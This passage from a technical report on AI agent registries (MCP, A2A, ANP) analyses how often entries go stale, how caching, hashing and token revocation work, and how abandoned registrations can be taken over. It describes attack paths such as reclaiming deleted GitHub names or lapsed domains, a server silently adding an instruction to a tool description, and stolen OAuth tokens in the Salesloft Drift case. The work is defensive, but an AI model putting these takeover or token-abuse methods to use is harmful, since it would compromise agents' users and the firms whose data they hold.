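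The 30-day result for entries is the most reliable because it was similar in three periods that didn't overlap (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). The 89-day results depend on servers that joined early, when the registry was small.

The prediction fails because a few servers account for most of the changes. Three quarters of the servers never changed during the study, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. In an extreme case, 95 of 100 servers would never change and the other five would change about every three days. That would also give roughly 1.47 changes a day, or 44 in a month, but only five servers would have changed.

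A directory that copies the whole registry every 30 days would therefore have about 12% of its entries wrong just before each new copy. The average share of wrong entries over the month would be between 6% and 12%, not 19%. The directory would also lack every server that had joined since the last copy.

The formula works for a single server if λ is that server's rate. The most active 5% of servers averaged about ten changes each, or roughly one every nine days. A copy of such a server's entry that is refreshed monthly is out of date about 71% of the time, while a monthly copy of a typical entry stays correct for the whole period.

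New servers change more often than old ones. Bharti followed one group of 5,594 new servers and counted 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days (a server-day is one server listed for one day) in their first week, compared with 6.9 in their tenth week. This fits Kraishan's finding that many servers change on the day they first appear.

Old entries also tend to understate what a server can do. Some short descriptions say how many tools the server offers. Publishers raised that number 248 times and lowered it 17 times. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. These are the publishers' own figures, but they suggest that by summer, a server may offer more tools than a user approved in the spring.

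### Rechecking the servers that changed before

A company that screens registry descriptions for signs of attack must screen them again when the text changes. Since a few servers account for most changes, it seems sensible to concentrate on those. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, then counting how many of the servers that changed afterwards had ranked near the top.

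Rechecking the top 5% caught between 26% and 29% of the known servers whose entries changed next. For short descriptions, the part the company screens, it caught only about 20%. It caught none of the newcomers, because a server with no history can't be ranked. Newcomers made up about half of the servers whose descriptions changed, so the policy found only 9% to 12% of the total.

Past changes help predict future ones. Of the servers that had rewritten their description in the first half of the study, 13.8% did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description. If the company rechecks the top-ranked 5%, or 609 servers, it covers nearly all of these. The ranking can't help it choose many more, because the remaining servers have identical records.

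### Rechecking when the hash changes

Bharti recommends storing a hash of the text with each security verdict and examining the server again as soon as the hash changes. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have required about 39 rechecks a day for the whole registry.

Estimating this work from the 3.3% figure gives too low a number, about 21 rechecks a day for 18,966 servers. The percentage counts a server once even if it changes five times, and it leaves out servers that join during the month. The first version of Bharti's study made much the same mistake.

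Examining new servers would probably take the company more time than rechecking old ones. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. At that pace, the company would examine five new servers for every changed one.

Bharti also recommends examining every server again at regular intervals, whether or not its hash has changed:

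| Policy | Examinations per day |
|---|---|
| Recheck when the hash changes | 39 |
| Examine all 18,966 servers every month | 630 |
| Examine all 18,966 servers every week | 2,700 |

These sweeps are partly meant to reach new entries, but a program that downloads the whole registry to compare hashes will see those anyway and could check them as soon as they appear. The sweeps are more useful as a backup in case that program makes mistakes, as Bharti's own scanner did.

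That scanner, a commercial service, had 18,543 current verdicts in July 2026. Of these, 747 were for text that the publisher had already replaced. In 368 cases, the publisher changed the text after the scan. In the other 379, the text was already out of date at the time of the scan, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. It no longer issues verdicts from a copy more than 24 hours old.

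Only 13 of the 747 outdated verdicts had passed their expiry date. An expiry date limits how long an error can last, but here it would have removed less than 2% of the errors that existed at the time. Bharti has not released the data behind these counts, which cover a single scanner.

A program should also keep its stored hash when a server disappears from the registry. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server vanished and came back, 12 of them with a different description. Most of these disappearances were probably brief faults, but a program that had deleted the old hash would treat the returning server as new and miss any change to its description.

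### What an unchanged entry leaves out

None of these policies covers the definitions a model reads when it chooses a tool. The registry doesn't store them, so Bharti couldn't measure how often they change. A server can add a field to its payment tool, or start sending payments elsewhere, and still count among the three quarters that never changed.

Comparing tool definitions directly would catch the new field but not the diverted payments, because a tool's code can change while its definition stays the same. Chen and colleagues also found answers that changed under the same version number.

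An entry can also stay the same because nobody maintains it. Afsar randomly picked 400 servers that are available through npm and run on a user's own computer, and tried to start each one once. 150 failed for reasons other than a missing package or login. A few might have started on a second attempt, but many of these entries probably describe software that no longer works, and rechecking the text would not reveal this.

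### ANP's crawlers and known-good hashes

To catch stale descriptions in ANP, Ehtesham and colleagues propose crawling them automatically and comparing them with known-good hashes. An ANP agent's owner publishes a list of descriptions at a fixed path on its domain, and search services visit the list repeatedly or accept registrations directly. Ehtesham and colleagues do not specify how often the services should visit.

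No comparable study of ANP descriptions exists, so the MCP figures are only a rough guide. If ANP descriptions changed as often as whole registry entries, a crawler that returned every 30 days would hold outdated descriptions of about 12% of its known agents just before each visit. Daily visits would reduce that to between 1% and 2%. Crawling can therefore keep an index fairly current with modest resources, especially if the crawler visits new and busy agents more often.

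The hashes are the weaker half of the proposal. They can't detect stale or replayed copies, which still match, and they go out of date whenever the owner publishes a legitimate update. If a crawler rejected every description that no longer matched its hash, it would exclude about 12% of its agents within a month, most of them probably because of legitimate updates.

The comparison is useful if a mismatch leads to a new review instead of a rejection, as Bharti recommends for MCP. Someone still has to decide whether the new version is good, because neither the hash nor the crawler can.

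### Cache lifetimes in MCP

A client can also learn of changes from the server itself. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a server has to state a lifetime with its tool list and several other results. The client may treat its copy as fresh while

current time < time of download + lifetime.

After that, the client should download the list again the next time it needs it. The rules discourage clients from doing this automatically in the background, so a client won't notice a change in a tool it isn't using.

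Lifetimes of a few minutes almost eliminate the problem for an honest server. If a tool list changes as often as a registry entry and has a five-minute lifetime, the formula gives about two seconds out of date per day. Tool lists may change more often, but even ten times as many changes would leave the list out of date for less than half a minute per day. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, MCP's official Python kit sets the lifetime to zero by default, so a client that follows this hint downloads the list every time, though clients don't have to follow it.

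The rules let a client go on using an expired copy of the tool list if it can't reach the server, and they set no limit on how long. An attacker who can block the connection could therefore keep a client on an old list. For a payment tool, the invoice agent should stop rather than use an expired copy.

A client may also download the list early if a call fails unexpectedly, for example because the tool no longer exists. This doesn't help with outdated calls that succeed, as in the GitHub case.

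A server can split a long list of tools into pages with separate lifetimes. If the tools change between two downloads, the client may combine an old page with a new one and compute a hash for a list that the server never published. The client should therefore download all the pages again before it compares hashes. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol advises servers to list tools in a fixed order. A client that pins the whole list should still sort the tools itself, because a server that ignores this advice could otherwise set off an alert by changing only the order.

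### Change notices

Unlike a lifetime, a change notice reports something that has already happened. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) explains how a client gets one:

1. The client opens a long-lived connection and asks for notices about changes to the tool list.
2. The server replies with the kinds of notice it agrees to send, which may not include everything the client asked for.
3. When the tools change, the server sends a notice. The client then treats its copy as out of date, even if the lifetime hasn't run out.

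Notices can't replace lifetimes, because an hour without a notice could mean either that the list is stable or that the server doesn't send notices. The client should check the server's reply in the second step to confirm that it has subscribed.

A client may also miss notices while it is disconnected. MCP's Python kit doesn't resend them or reconnect on its own, according to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, so a client that reconnects has to download the list again. The PHP kit doesn't automatically send these notices to clients that use an older version of the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*.

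Both methods depend on the server's honesty. A provider could declare a one-year lifetime for a tool's description, then add a new instruction to it and send no notice. The client would keep its old, harmless copy until its next download, then read the new instruction. Pinning catches the change because the client itself compares the new text with the old.

### Agent Cards

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends but doesn't require standard HTTP caching for Agent Cards. This includes conditional requests, which let a client use the tag on an expired copy to check whether the copy is still current.

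If a server states no lifetime, the client may choose its own. In one client library, a2a-rust, the default is five minutes.

The specification's caching rules don't include a way to notify customers that a card has changed. Its push notifications report progress on a task, so the accounting firm can't use them to tell customers that the invoice agent has stopped accepting foreign currency. If a purchasing agent's copy of the card is one day old and has a lifetime of one week, the agent could keep sending foreign-currency invoices for six more days. The firm can prevent most of these errors by shortening the card's lifetime a week before a planned change, as website owners often do before moving to a new address.

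A2A's discovery guide says that cards "typically change infrequently". That is plausible and consistent with the MCP figures, but nobody seems to have measured how often cards change.

### Alerts for a client with 50 servers

Suppose a client uses 50 MCP servers and raises an alert whenever the registry entry of one of them changes. In 30 days it observes 50 × 30 = 1,500 server-days. Multiplying this by Bharti's rates gives the expected number of alerts:

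| Alert when | Servers typical of the whole registry | Servers listed for about ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the entry changes | 22 | 10 |
| The short description changes | 3 | 1 |

The 22 alerts in the first row would come from about six of the 50 servers, and the busiest two or three would probably account for 13 of them. A client that used none of the busy servers would get far fewer alerts that month.

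Alerts about a new host would be rarer still. In Kraishan's census, 370 of the 21,643 servers had moved to another host since joining the registry. At that rate, fewer than one of the client's 50 servers, on average, would have moved since joining. The client could therefore alert a person immediately to every new host and every new description, and collect the other changes in a weekly list.

These estimates don't cover a client that pins tool definitions, because Bharti's study doesn't report how often those definitions change. Such a client can measure this itself by recording the hashes of its servers' tool definitions for a month before it turns on the alerts.

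## Credentials that expire, and credentials that should have

If a purchasing agent has an outdated Agent Card, downloading the card again usually fixes the problem. An outdated credential is harder to deal with, because other companies' servers may go on accepting it. For example, the accounting firm forgot to cancel the payment token when it retired the invoice agent.

A credential expires at a time the issuer set in advance. The issuer can also revoke it before then, or suspend it temporarily and restore it later. Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and retiring the old one, but people often skip the second step. If the firm creates a new payment key but leaves the old one working, a thief could use either key.

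An OAuth access token usually lasts minutes or hours. An agent often also holds a refresh token, which lasts much longer. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, to get a new access token.

### Lapsing too early and lasting too long

Suppose the invoice agent starts paying 400 invoices on Friday evening and its access token expires after 250. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server must answer an expired token with an error. An agent with a refresh token can get a new access token and carry on. But clients should not assume they will receive refresh tokens, because the authorization server decides whether to issue them. Without one, the remaining 150 invoices may go unpaid until someone logs in again on Monday.

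The employee who handles the complaints may then replace the token with a key that never expires, or switch off the check that stopped the payments. The work runs smoothly afterwards, but the firm now has a credential that will stay valid after it is no longer needed. Unlike a token that expires too early, this credential produces no error message to alert the firm before someone misuses it.

MCP let client programs register automatically with an authorization server, but Parecki (2025) points out that clients had no standard way to check whether an earlier registration was still valid. Some developers therefore had the client register again at every login, and the old registrations piled up on the server.

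### How a server finds out about a revocation

OAuth has a standard way to ask an issuer to revoke a token. Revocation changes the issuer's records, but the payment provider's server may not check them. If the server checks only the token's signature and expiry date, it will accept a revoked token until it expires. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* makes the same point in its title, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation extremely hard or even impossible when the receiver validates tokens entirely offline.

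**Short lifetimes** remove the need for a check. The issuer creates tokens that last, say, five minutes and refuses to renew them for an agent whose authority it has withdrawn.

OAuth's **token introspection** standard lets a server ask the issuer whether a token is still active. If the server asks on every request, revocation takes effect almost at once, but each request has to wait for the reply, and the issuer can see when and where the agent uses its token.

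**A published status list** gives each credential a numbered position in a long string of bits, where a 1 can mean "revoked". The server downloads the whole string and looks up the position, so the issuer can't tell which credential the server is checking. The W3C's Bitstring Status List, a standard since May 2025, requires at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, or less when compressed.

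**Pushed security events** are signed messages that an issuer sends to subscribers when something changes, as in OpenID's Shared Signals Framework. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies this to agents. A program guarding the agent's keys subscribes to events from the company's identity provider and destroys the keys if the provider revokes the agent's access.

| Method | Delay before a revocation takes effect | What the issuer can see | If the issuer is offline |
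|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Up to the token's lifetime | Each renewal | Agents stop as their tokens run out |
| Asking each time | Almost none | Each use of the token | The server has to refuse the request or guess |
| Status list | Up to the age the server allows for its copy | Which servers download the list | The server can use its copy until it is too old |
| Pushed event | Usually seconds | Which servers subscribe | No events arrive, as on a day without revocations |

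The last column matters most in an attack, because a thief who can block the server's connection to the issuer can keep the server from learning that a credential has been revoked. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a proposed infrastructure for registering and finding agents, addresses this with a rule published in November. The result of a status check should include its source, the time of the observation and information about its freshness. Here "should" means a strong recommendation, not an absolute requirement. The requirement for failed checks is stricter, and software must not interpret them as "active".

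With those details, the payment provider could set its own limits on how old a status result can be. It might accept a 15-minute-old result when an agent wants to read an invoice, but require a new one before a payment. Without them, it couldn't tell whether an "active" result was a week old. Xu also numbers each status change, so a server that receives number 41 after number 39 can detect that it missed one. If the gap remains, sensitive actions should stop or the check should return "indeterminate".

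### The exposure window

The time during which a server still accepts a revoked token is its exposure window. If *R* is the token's remaining lifetime and *C* is the longest time the server reuses a status answer, then

exposure window ≤ the smaller of *R* and *C*.

If the firm revokes a one-hour token just after issuing it, servers that don't check its status will accept it for almost an hour. If the payment provider checks but caches each answer for 15 minutes, it will accept the token for at most about 15 minutes. When revocation comes at a random moment in the hour, the token remains usable for an average of 30 minutes without checks and about 7 minutes with cached checks.

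Caching delays can add up. If the provider keeps an answer for 15 minutes and got it from a gateway whose own copy was already up to 15 minutes old, a revoked token can still be accepted for up to 30 minutes. Revoking only the access token also achieves little if a thief has the refresh token, because he can use it to request another access token.

The formula covers only the time after someone revokes the token. If the token was stolen, the firm also has to count the time before anyone notices the theft, which can be far longer.

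### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift reach customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies store sales and support records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

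From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the theft involved no flaw in Salesforce, since the requests carried valid tokens. The thieves had taken refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (The Hacker News, 2025).

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce a day later, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). In its public notice of 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services, which would invalidate their old tokens, but did not mention that tokens had been stolen. Google warned of the theft on 26 August.

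About twelve days passed between the first known data theft and the revocation. Cutting a status cache from 15 minutes to one would have made no noticeable difference. One-hour access tokens wouldn't have helped much either, because a working refresh token could have replaced them nearly 300 times in that period. Tying the refresh tokens to a key on Salesloft's production servers might have stopped the thieves, unless they had stolen that key too.

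Revoking the Drift tokens also didn't disable the other credentials that the thieves had searched for in the copied records. Field Effect lists Amazon cloud keys, Snowflake tokens and passwords among the stolen data, and each of these could work until its owner cancelled it. The security firm Wiz therefore advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, not only Salesforce.

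The invoice agent holds tokens for other companies' systems, much as Drift did, although Drift was not an MCP or A2A agent. Those companies can't easily tell the invoice agent from someone who has copied its tokens.

### When the invoice agent has passed on its authority

Suppose the invoice agent gives part of its authority to a matching agent, which compares invoices with orders. The matching agent passes part of that authority to a scheduling agent, which sets payment dates. Each agent has its own one-hour access token. The issuer created the invoice agent's token at 9:00, the matching agent's at 9:20 and the scheduling agent's at 9:30.

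At 9:35 the firm revokes the invoice agent's token. How long the three tokens keep working depends on what the servers check:

| Check | Invoice agent's token works until | Matching agent's | Scheduling agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | 10:00 | 10:20 | 10:30 |
| Expiry only, but no token may outlast the one it came from | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Each token's own status, with answers cached for 15 minutes | 9:50 | 10:20 | 10:30 |
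| Status of every token in the chain, with answers cached for 15 minutes | 9:50 | 9:50 | 9:50 |

The revoked token stops working by 9:50, but the other two work for another 30 and 40 minutes because nobody has revoked them. If the agents holding those two also have refresh tokens, they could keep their access indefinitely. An administrator who tests only the revoked token would miss this and think that checking each token's own status works well.

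To check the whole chain, a server needs each token to reference the one it came from. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* suggests this, but notes that the delay grows with the length of the chain. Alternatively, the issuer can revoke all the dependent credentials. In *xChk* (2026), deleting an agent also revokes the agents below it and their API keys. This is straightforward on a single platform with a record of every agent, but harder if the scheduling agent belongs to another company. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single handover well but has no way to chain several. A2A leaves authorization to other protocols.

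Revoking everything below an agent can also cut off agents that still have valid authority. The matching agent, for example, might do the same work for the firm's payroll department under a separate authorization that is still valid. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes one link in the chain instead of a whole agent. An agent stays active while it has another valid source of authority and is cut off when it loses the last one, even if it is in a different organization.

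Work that an agent has already handed over may also go ahead after the agent's credential expires. If the scheduling agent placed a payment order in the provider's queue at 9:34, the provider may carry it out the next day without checking a token again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a cancellation in MCP or A2A doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped, because both protocols treat cancellation as a request.

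The proposed remedy retires the original grant of authority and has every provider install a barrier that blocks later actions based on it. The system then accounts for messages still in transit between providers. It reports the old authority as finished only if every provider has supplied evidence. If any provider can't, the result stays "indeterminate" however long the firm waits.

In simulated tests without real providers, an already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authority. Adding the barrier blocked the action in two other runs. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but not whether payment providers would agree to install it.

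### The dispute over short lifetimes

With five-minute tokens, all three agents in the example would have lost access by 9:40 without any server checking a status list, provided the issuer refused to renew the tokens. Short lifetimes also limit a thief who has only the access token, even if nobody discovers the theft, whereas revocation works only after someone notices a problem.

The objection to short-lived tokens is that agents often work for hours or days. An agent with five-minute tokens has to renew 96 times in an eight-hour job. A thousand agents working around the clock would make 288,000 renewals a day, compared with 24,000 for one-hour tokens. A modern server can handle that many requests, but the agents depend much more on the issuer staying online. If it goes offline for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens stops. With one-hour tokens and staggered renewals, only about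 one in six tokens would expire during the outage.

Renewing a short-lived access token requires a longer-lasting secret, so short lifetimes partly move the problem to the refresh token or key used for renewal. *Agent Authenticator* reduces this risk by keeping the agent's key in secure hardware and tying each access token to it. Someone who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key. An intruder who controls the agent's computer couldn't extract the key, but could still get the hardware to sign requests.

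The argument for short lifetimes is strongest where agents have no common provider. An issuer on the open internet doesn't know everyone who has seen its credentials, so it can't notify them all when it revokes one. Otsuka and colleagues' survey found no standard that covers an agent's identity from beginning to end, and in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, there is no central authority to run a shared revocation service. A status list helps because a credential can include the list's address, so any verifier can fetch the list. But the issuer has to keep the list online for as long as its credentials last.

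One compromise is a heartbeat, which makes an agent's credential depend on regular proof that its parent agent is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design that works this way. If the parent disappears, the credentials below it soon stop working. This limits how long they can outlast the parent (the design's "zombie window"), but a broken connection could also stop healthy agents.

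Much of the dispute goes away if the rules depend on the action. An hour-long token is probably safe enough for reading invoices. For payments, the provider could accept the same token but check with the issuer each time that it is still valid, since half a second's delay hardly matters for a bank transfer. If the issuer had an outage, the invoice agent would stop making payments but could continue its other work.

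### Tokens in public view

Some credentials leak because their owners publish them. The MCP directory mcp.so lets developers post sample configurations, and its template included a field for a GitHub token. Some developers misunderstood it and pasted in their own tokens, even for servers that had nothing to do with GitHub. Li and Gao found 9 GitHub tokens in 5,659 configurations, and 5 still worked in July 2025. A thief could have used such a token to change the owner's code and add malicious tool descriptions to a genuine server.

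Nine in 5,659 is about one configuration in 630, so the mistake was rare, but it's more worrying that over half of the exposed tokens still worked. Li and Gao reported the leaks to mcp.so and received no response. When they later repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired, and concluded that the earlier tokens were no longer accessible. Their removal from the pages doesn't show that anyone revoked them, and anyone who had copied one could have kept it.

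Automated searches make such leaks more dangerous. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that carry out attacks, to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Other agents then used the compromised applications inside the victims' organizations. In the same month, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers were stealing access tokens for AI services to use the models at someone else's expense. An owner who deletes an exposed secret the next morning may therefore be too late, and should also revoke it.

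Long-lived keys are common on MCP servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, contacted 7,973 live servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Almost half of the servers that used authentication therefore relied on a static token or key. Such keys often have no expiry date, but the study didn't measure how old they were or how often owners changed them.

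If a server holds private data, having no authentication is worse than having a credential that can be stolen. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records.

Padilla found an even larger gap in July 2026, when 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested lacked OAuth. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so their results don't show that adoption fell. Padilla had also confirmed 640 servers but tested only some of them, and those open to anyone may have been easier to test.

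### MCP's changing authorization rules

Many of these servers date from a time when MCP asked for less. The protocol has revised its authorization rules four times:

| Revision | Main change for remote servers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release, with no required authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for logging in |
| June 2025 | Servers must say which authorization server they use and accept only tokens meant for them |
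| November 2025 | Clients should identify themselves with a web address that holds their details, instead of registering automatically |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server has answered, and automatic registration becomes a deprecated feature |

The March 2025 revision also requires clients to use PKCE, a protection against stolen login codes. The client generates a secret for each login and at first sends only a value derived from it. It sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code for a token, so someone who has intercepted only the code can't use it.

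The June rule limits the damage from a leaked token, because a token for the accounting firm's calendar server won't work at its payment server. The November change addresses the buildup of registrations that Parecki describes. The client's web address serves as its identifier, so the authorization server can read the client's current details there instead of storing a new entry for every login.

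Model Context Protocol (2026) adds an explanation of how clients can request refresh tokens. This should make early lapses less common, but it also means more clients will hold a long-lasting secret.

None of this requires a server to use OAuth. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) states that the June 2025 revision made OAuth mandatory for hosted servers, but authorization is optional in the current text, and the rules apply only to servers that support it. Programs that run on the user's own computer shouldn't follow these rules and should instead take their credentials from the local environment. Those credentials are often API keys in a settings file, much like the ones developers pasted into mcp.so.

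The July 2026 text also builds on neither OAuth's revocation standard nor its introspection standard. A server has to reject an expired token, but how soon it detects a revoked one depends largely on the server's owner.

Even servers that adopted OAuth often had security flaws. Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in the 119 they could fully test, with at least one in every server. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of these servers, but the rate among all OAuth servers is probably lower, because the researchers selected only servers that supported automatic registration. On some servers, an attacker could register a program with his own return address and persuade a user to approve it, and the server would then send the attacker the login code.

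Hosting platforms may improve security faster than the specification does. *Characterizing Network Centralization* found that no server behind the gateway of Smithery, a large MCP host, allowed access without a login, while 35% of servers hosted elsewhere did. The 35% is rough because it represents only seven open servers. But Smithery's gateway requires a token whether or not the developer has thought about security, and a platform could set short token lifetimes and check for revocation in the same way.

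## Orphaned registrations

When the accounting firm retires the invoice agent, it could revoke every token on time and still leave the agent in a registry. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and permissions. If the owner only revokes access, the agent may keep its registration and the trust that other systems place in it.

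A registration is orphaned if a registry still lists it but nobody entitled to the agent controls or maintains it. This can be true whether or not the endpoint responds. An abandoned server can run for years, and a dead one seems to be working again when a stranger takes over its address.

### Three hard cases

A registration can be orphaned even while the agent answers every request. Suppose an employee registers an agent through a personal GitHub account and then leaves the company. The agent keeps running, but only the former employee can correct its registry entry. The company avoids this problem if a colleague takes over the agent and can log in to the server, the domain and the registry. Attackers can also use the accounts of people who have left, as the attacker who changed the Mastra packages did with a former contributor's account.

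The registration is also orphaned if the company could take control but has forgotten that the agent exists, because nobody will notice when the domain comes up for renewal. Padilla reported flaws to the developers of MCP servers and found that some had abandoned their code while the servers stayed online.

In the second case, the endpoint is dead but the owner still holds the domain. This registration is broken rather than orphaned, because the owner can repair or remove it and no stranger can use the address. It becomes orphaned when the owner loses the domain, but a client that tries the endpoint will get the same error before and after.

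The third case is a retired agent with open data streams. Suppose the firm removes the invoice agent from both registries, but a customer's system keeps sending copies of invoices to the agent's online storage. No registration is left, but the storage carries a risk similar to that of an orphaned registration. If the firm stops paying for the storage and the hosting company releases its address, whoever claims the address next may receive the invoices. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* therefore advises owners to transfer or shut down everything that holds an agent's data.

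### How a stranger takes over an abandoned name

Many MCP registries store only a link to a server's code, usually on GitHub. Suppose a developer called alice has listed a server in one of them:

1. She deletes her GitHub account. The registry keeps her entry, but its link now leads to an error page.
2. After 90 days, GitHub lets anyone register the name alice.
3. A stranger registers it and creates a repository with the same name as the old one.
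4. The link in the registry works again and leads to the stranger's code, still under alice's name.

The stranger never has to contact the registry or guess a password.

If alice renames her account instead, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, and the old name becomes available. If someone else registers the old name and recreates the repository, GitHub stops forwarding and visitors reach the newcomer's code. The link works the whole time, so a program that looks for broken links would not detect the change. The entry is stale rather than orphaned, since alice could still correct it.

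Anyone who registers a lapsed domain controls its website and every subdomain, and receives all email sent to it. Many services reset a password by sending a link to the account's email address, so the new owner may also get into old accounts at registries and code hosts.

A domain's owner can lose control of an address within it by leaving an old DNS record in place. Suppose the accounting firm pointed invoices.billing.example at a server name provided by a hosting company, then closed the hosting account but forgot to delete the DNS record. If the hosting company lets another customer claim the old server name, requests to invoices.billing.example will reach that customer. The customer can probably also get a TLS certificate for the subdomain, because certificate authorities accept control of the web server as evidence of control over the name. Meanwhile, the firm keeps renewing billing.example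 and has no reason to suspect a problem.

### A takeover that happened

The clearest real example involves AgreeTo, an add-in for Microsoft Outlook. It was not an agent, but it worked much like a remote MCP server. Microsoft's store held a short description and a web address, and Outlook loaded whatever that address served.

According to Koi Security, a developer published AgreeTo, a meeting-scheduling tool, in December 2022 and later abandoned it. The project's own domain expired, and by July 2024 users of its Chrome extension were complaining that the site was gone. Google removed the dead extension in February 2025, but Microsoft kept listing the add-in. The add-in's address was a free-standing name at the hosting company Vercel, and that name became available after someone deleted the old deployment.

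An attacker claimed the name and put a fake Microsoft login page there, which users saw inside Outlook when they opened the add-in. Koi got into the attacker's poorly secured data store and found the details of more than 4,000 victims, including passwords and card numbers. The Hacker News (2026) describes the add-in as the first known malicious one for Outlook found in use.

Microsoft had reviewed the add-in's description once, when the developer submitted it. The description included permission to read and change the user's email, which still applied after the takeover. The attacker didn't use this permission, but an agent's registration could pass on old permissions in the same way.

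### billing.example changes hands

One registry still lists the invoice agent when a stranger buys its lapsed domain, billing.example. He can then copy the agent's old Agent Card and put it back at the usual path.

Checking that the domain exactly matched the one in the contract stopped the impostor at billings.example, but the same check can't detect that the correct domain has a new owner. The purchasing agent then sends its invoices to the new owner, who can see who the agent's suppliers are and how much it owes them.

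A decentralized identifier based on the domain doesn't necessarily help, because in its basic form it passes to the domain's next owner. If the firm's identifier was did:wba:billing.example:invoices, its key file is on billing.example, and the new owner can replace the firm's public key with his own.

The stranger doesn't have the firm's old private key, so he couldn't fool a client that stored the matching public key, uses an identifier containing a key fingerprint, or checks did:webvh's history of key changes.

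He could also publish under example.billing in the official MCP Registry. He would pass its domain check, because he does own the domain.

### Li and Gao's search for available names

In June and July 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, host server files themselves. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) only link to files hosted elsewhere. These four accounted for 52,539 of the servers, more than 99% of which were hosted on GitHub.

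The researchers requested every link in these four registries and found that 1,379 (2.6%) were dead. They then checked whether the GitHub account in each dead link still existed. In 212 cases it didn't, so a stranger could have registered the account name and recreated the server. Most of the other accounts still existed, so only their holders could have restored the servers at those addresses.

Li and Gao also checked the working links for renamed accounts and found 304 entries whose old account name was free:

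| Registry | Dead link, account name free | Working link, old account name free | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 111 | 98 | 209 |
| MCP Store | 5 | 155 | 160 |
| MCP Market | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| Pulse MCP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 212 | 304 | 516 |

In 139 of the 304 cases, the registry also had an entry with the same name under the developer's new account. A user searching for the server would see two entries and might pick the one a stranger could take over.

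The 516 entries make up about 1% of all entries in the four registries. They are opportunities for a takeover, but the study didn't check whether anyone had used them. Li and Gao didn't register any of the names, so they didn't test whether GitHub would have allowed it. Some names may still have been in the 90-day waiting period. There may also be fewer than 516 distinct servers, because several registries may list the same one.

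A registry that deleted every dead link would have removed the 212 entries in the first column but none of the 304 in the second. It would also have removed more than 1,100 entries that nobody could have hijacked in this way.

Li and Gao's scanner does better because it checks whether the account name is free as well as whether the link works. But it can warn a user only before a takeover. Once a stranger has registered the name, the link works and the account exists, so both checks pass. A registry could detect the change by storing the numeric ID that GitHub assigns to each account, because a new account with the same name gets a different ID.

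### How many entries are dead?

Other studies give much higher figures than 2.6%, mainly because they count different things. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that only 49.1% of 17,630 entries from six marketplaces were valid. The valid count excluded placeholders, templates, unmodified copies and projects with no update for a year.

| Study | Entries counted as dead or missing | Share | Meaning |
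|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao, mid-2025 | 1,379 of 52,539 | 2.6% | The link returned an error |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | 8,974 of 17,630 | 50.9% | The entry failed a test of quality or activity |
| Kraishan, August 2026 | 2,548 of 17,190 | 14.8% | The code repository was missing |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 193 of 464 | 41.6% | A server found on 21 July was absent on 24 July |
| *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* | 103 of 179 | 57.5% | The endpoint didn't accept a connection within five seconds |

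Guo and colleagues' figure is the least informative about orphans, because a small unit converter may need no updates for years and a placeholder may belong to a developer who plans to finish it. They report that 21.9% of the servers they kept as valid had been inactive for more than a year, so they don't seem to have applied the one-year rule consistently.

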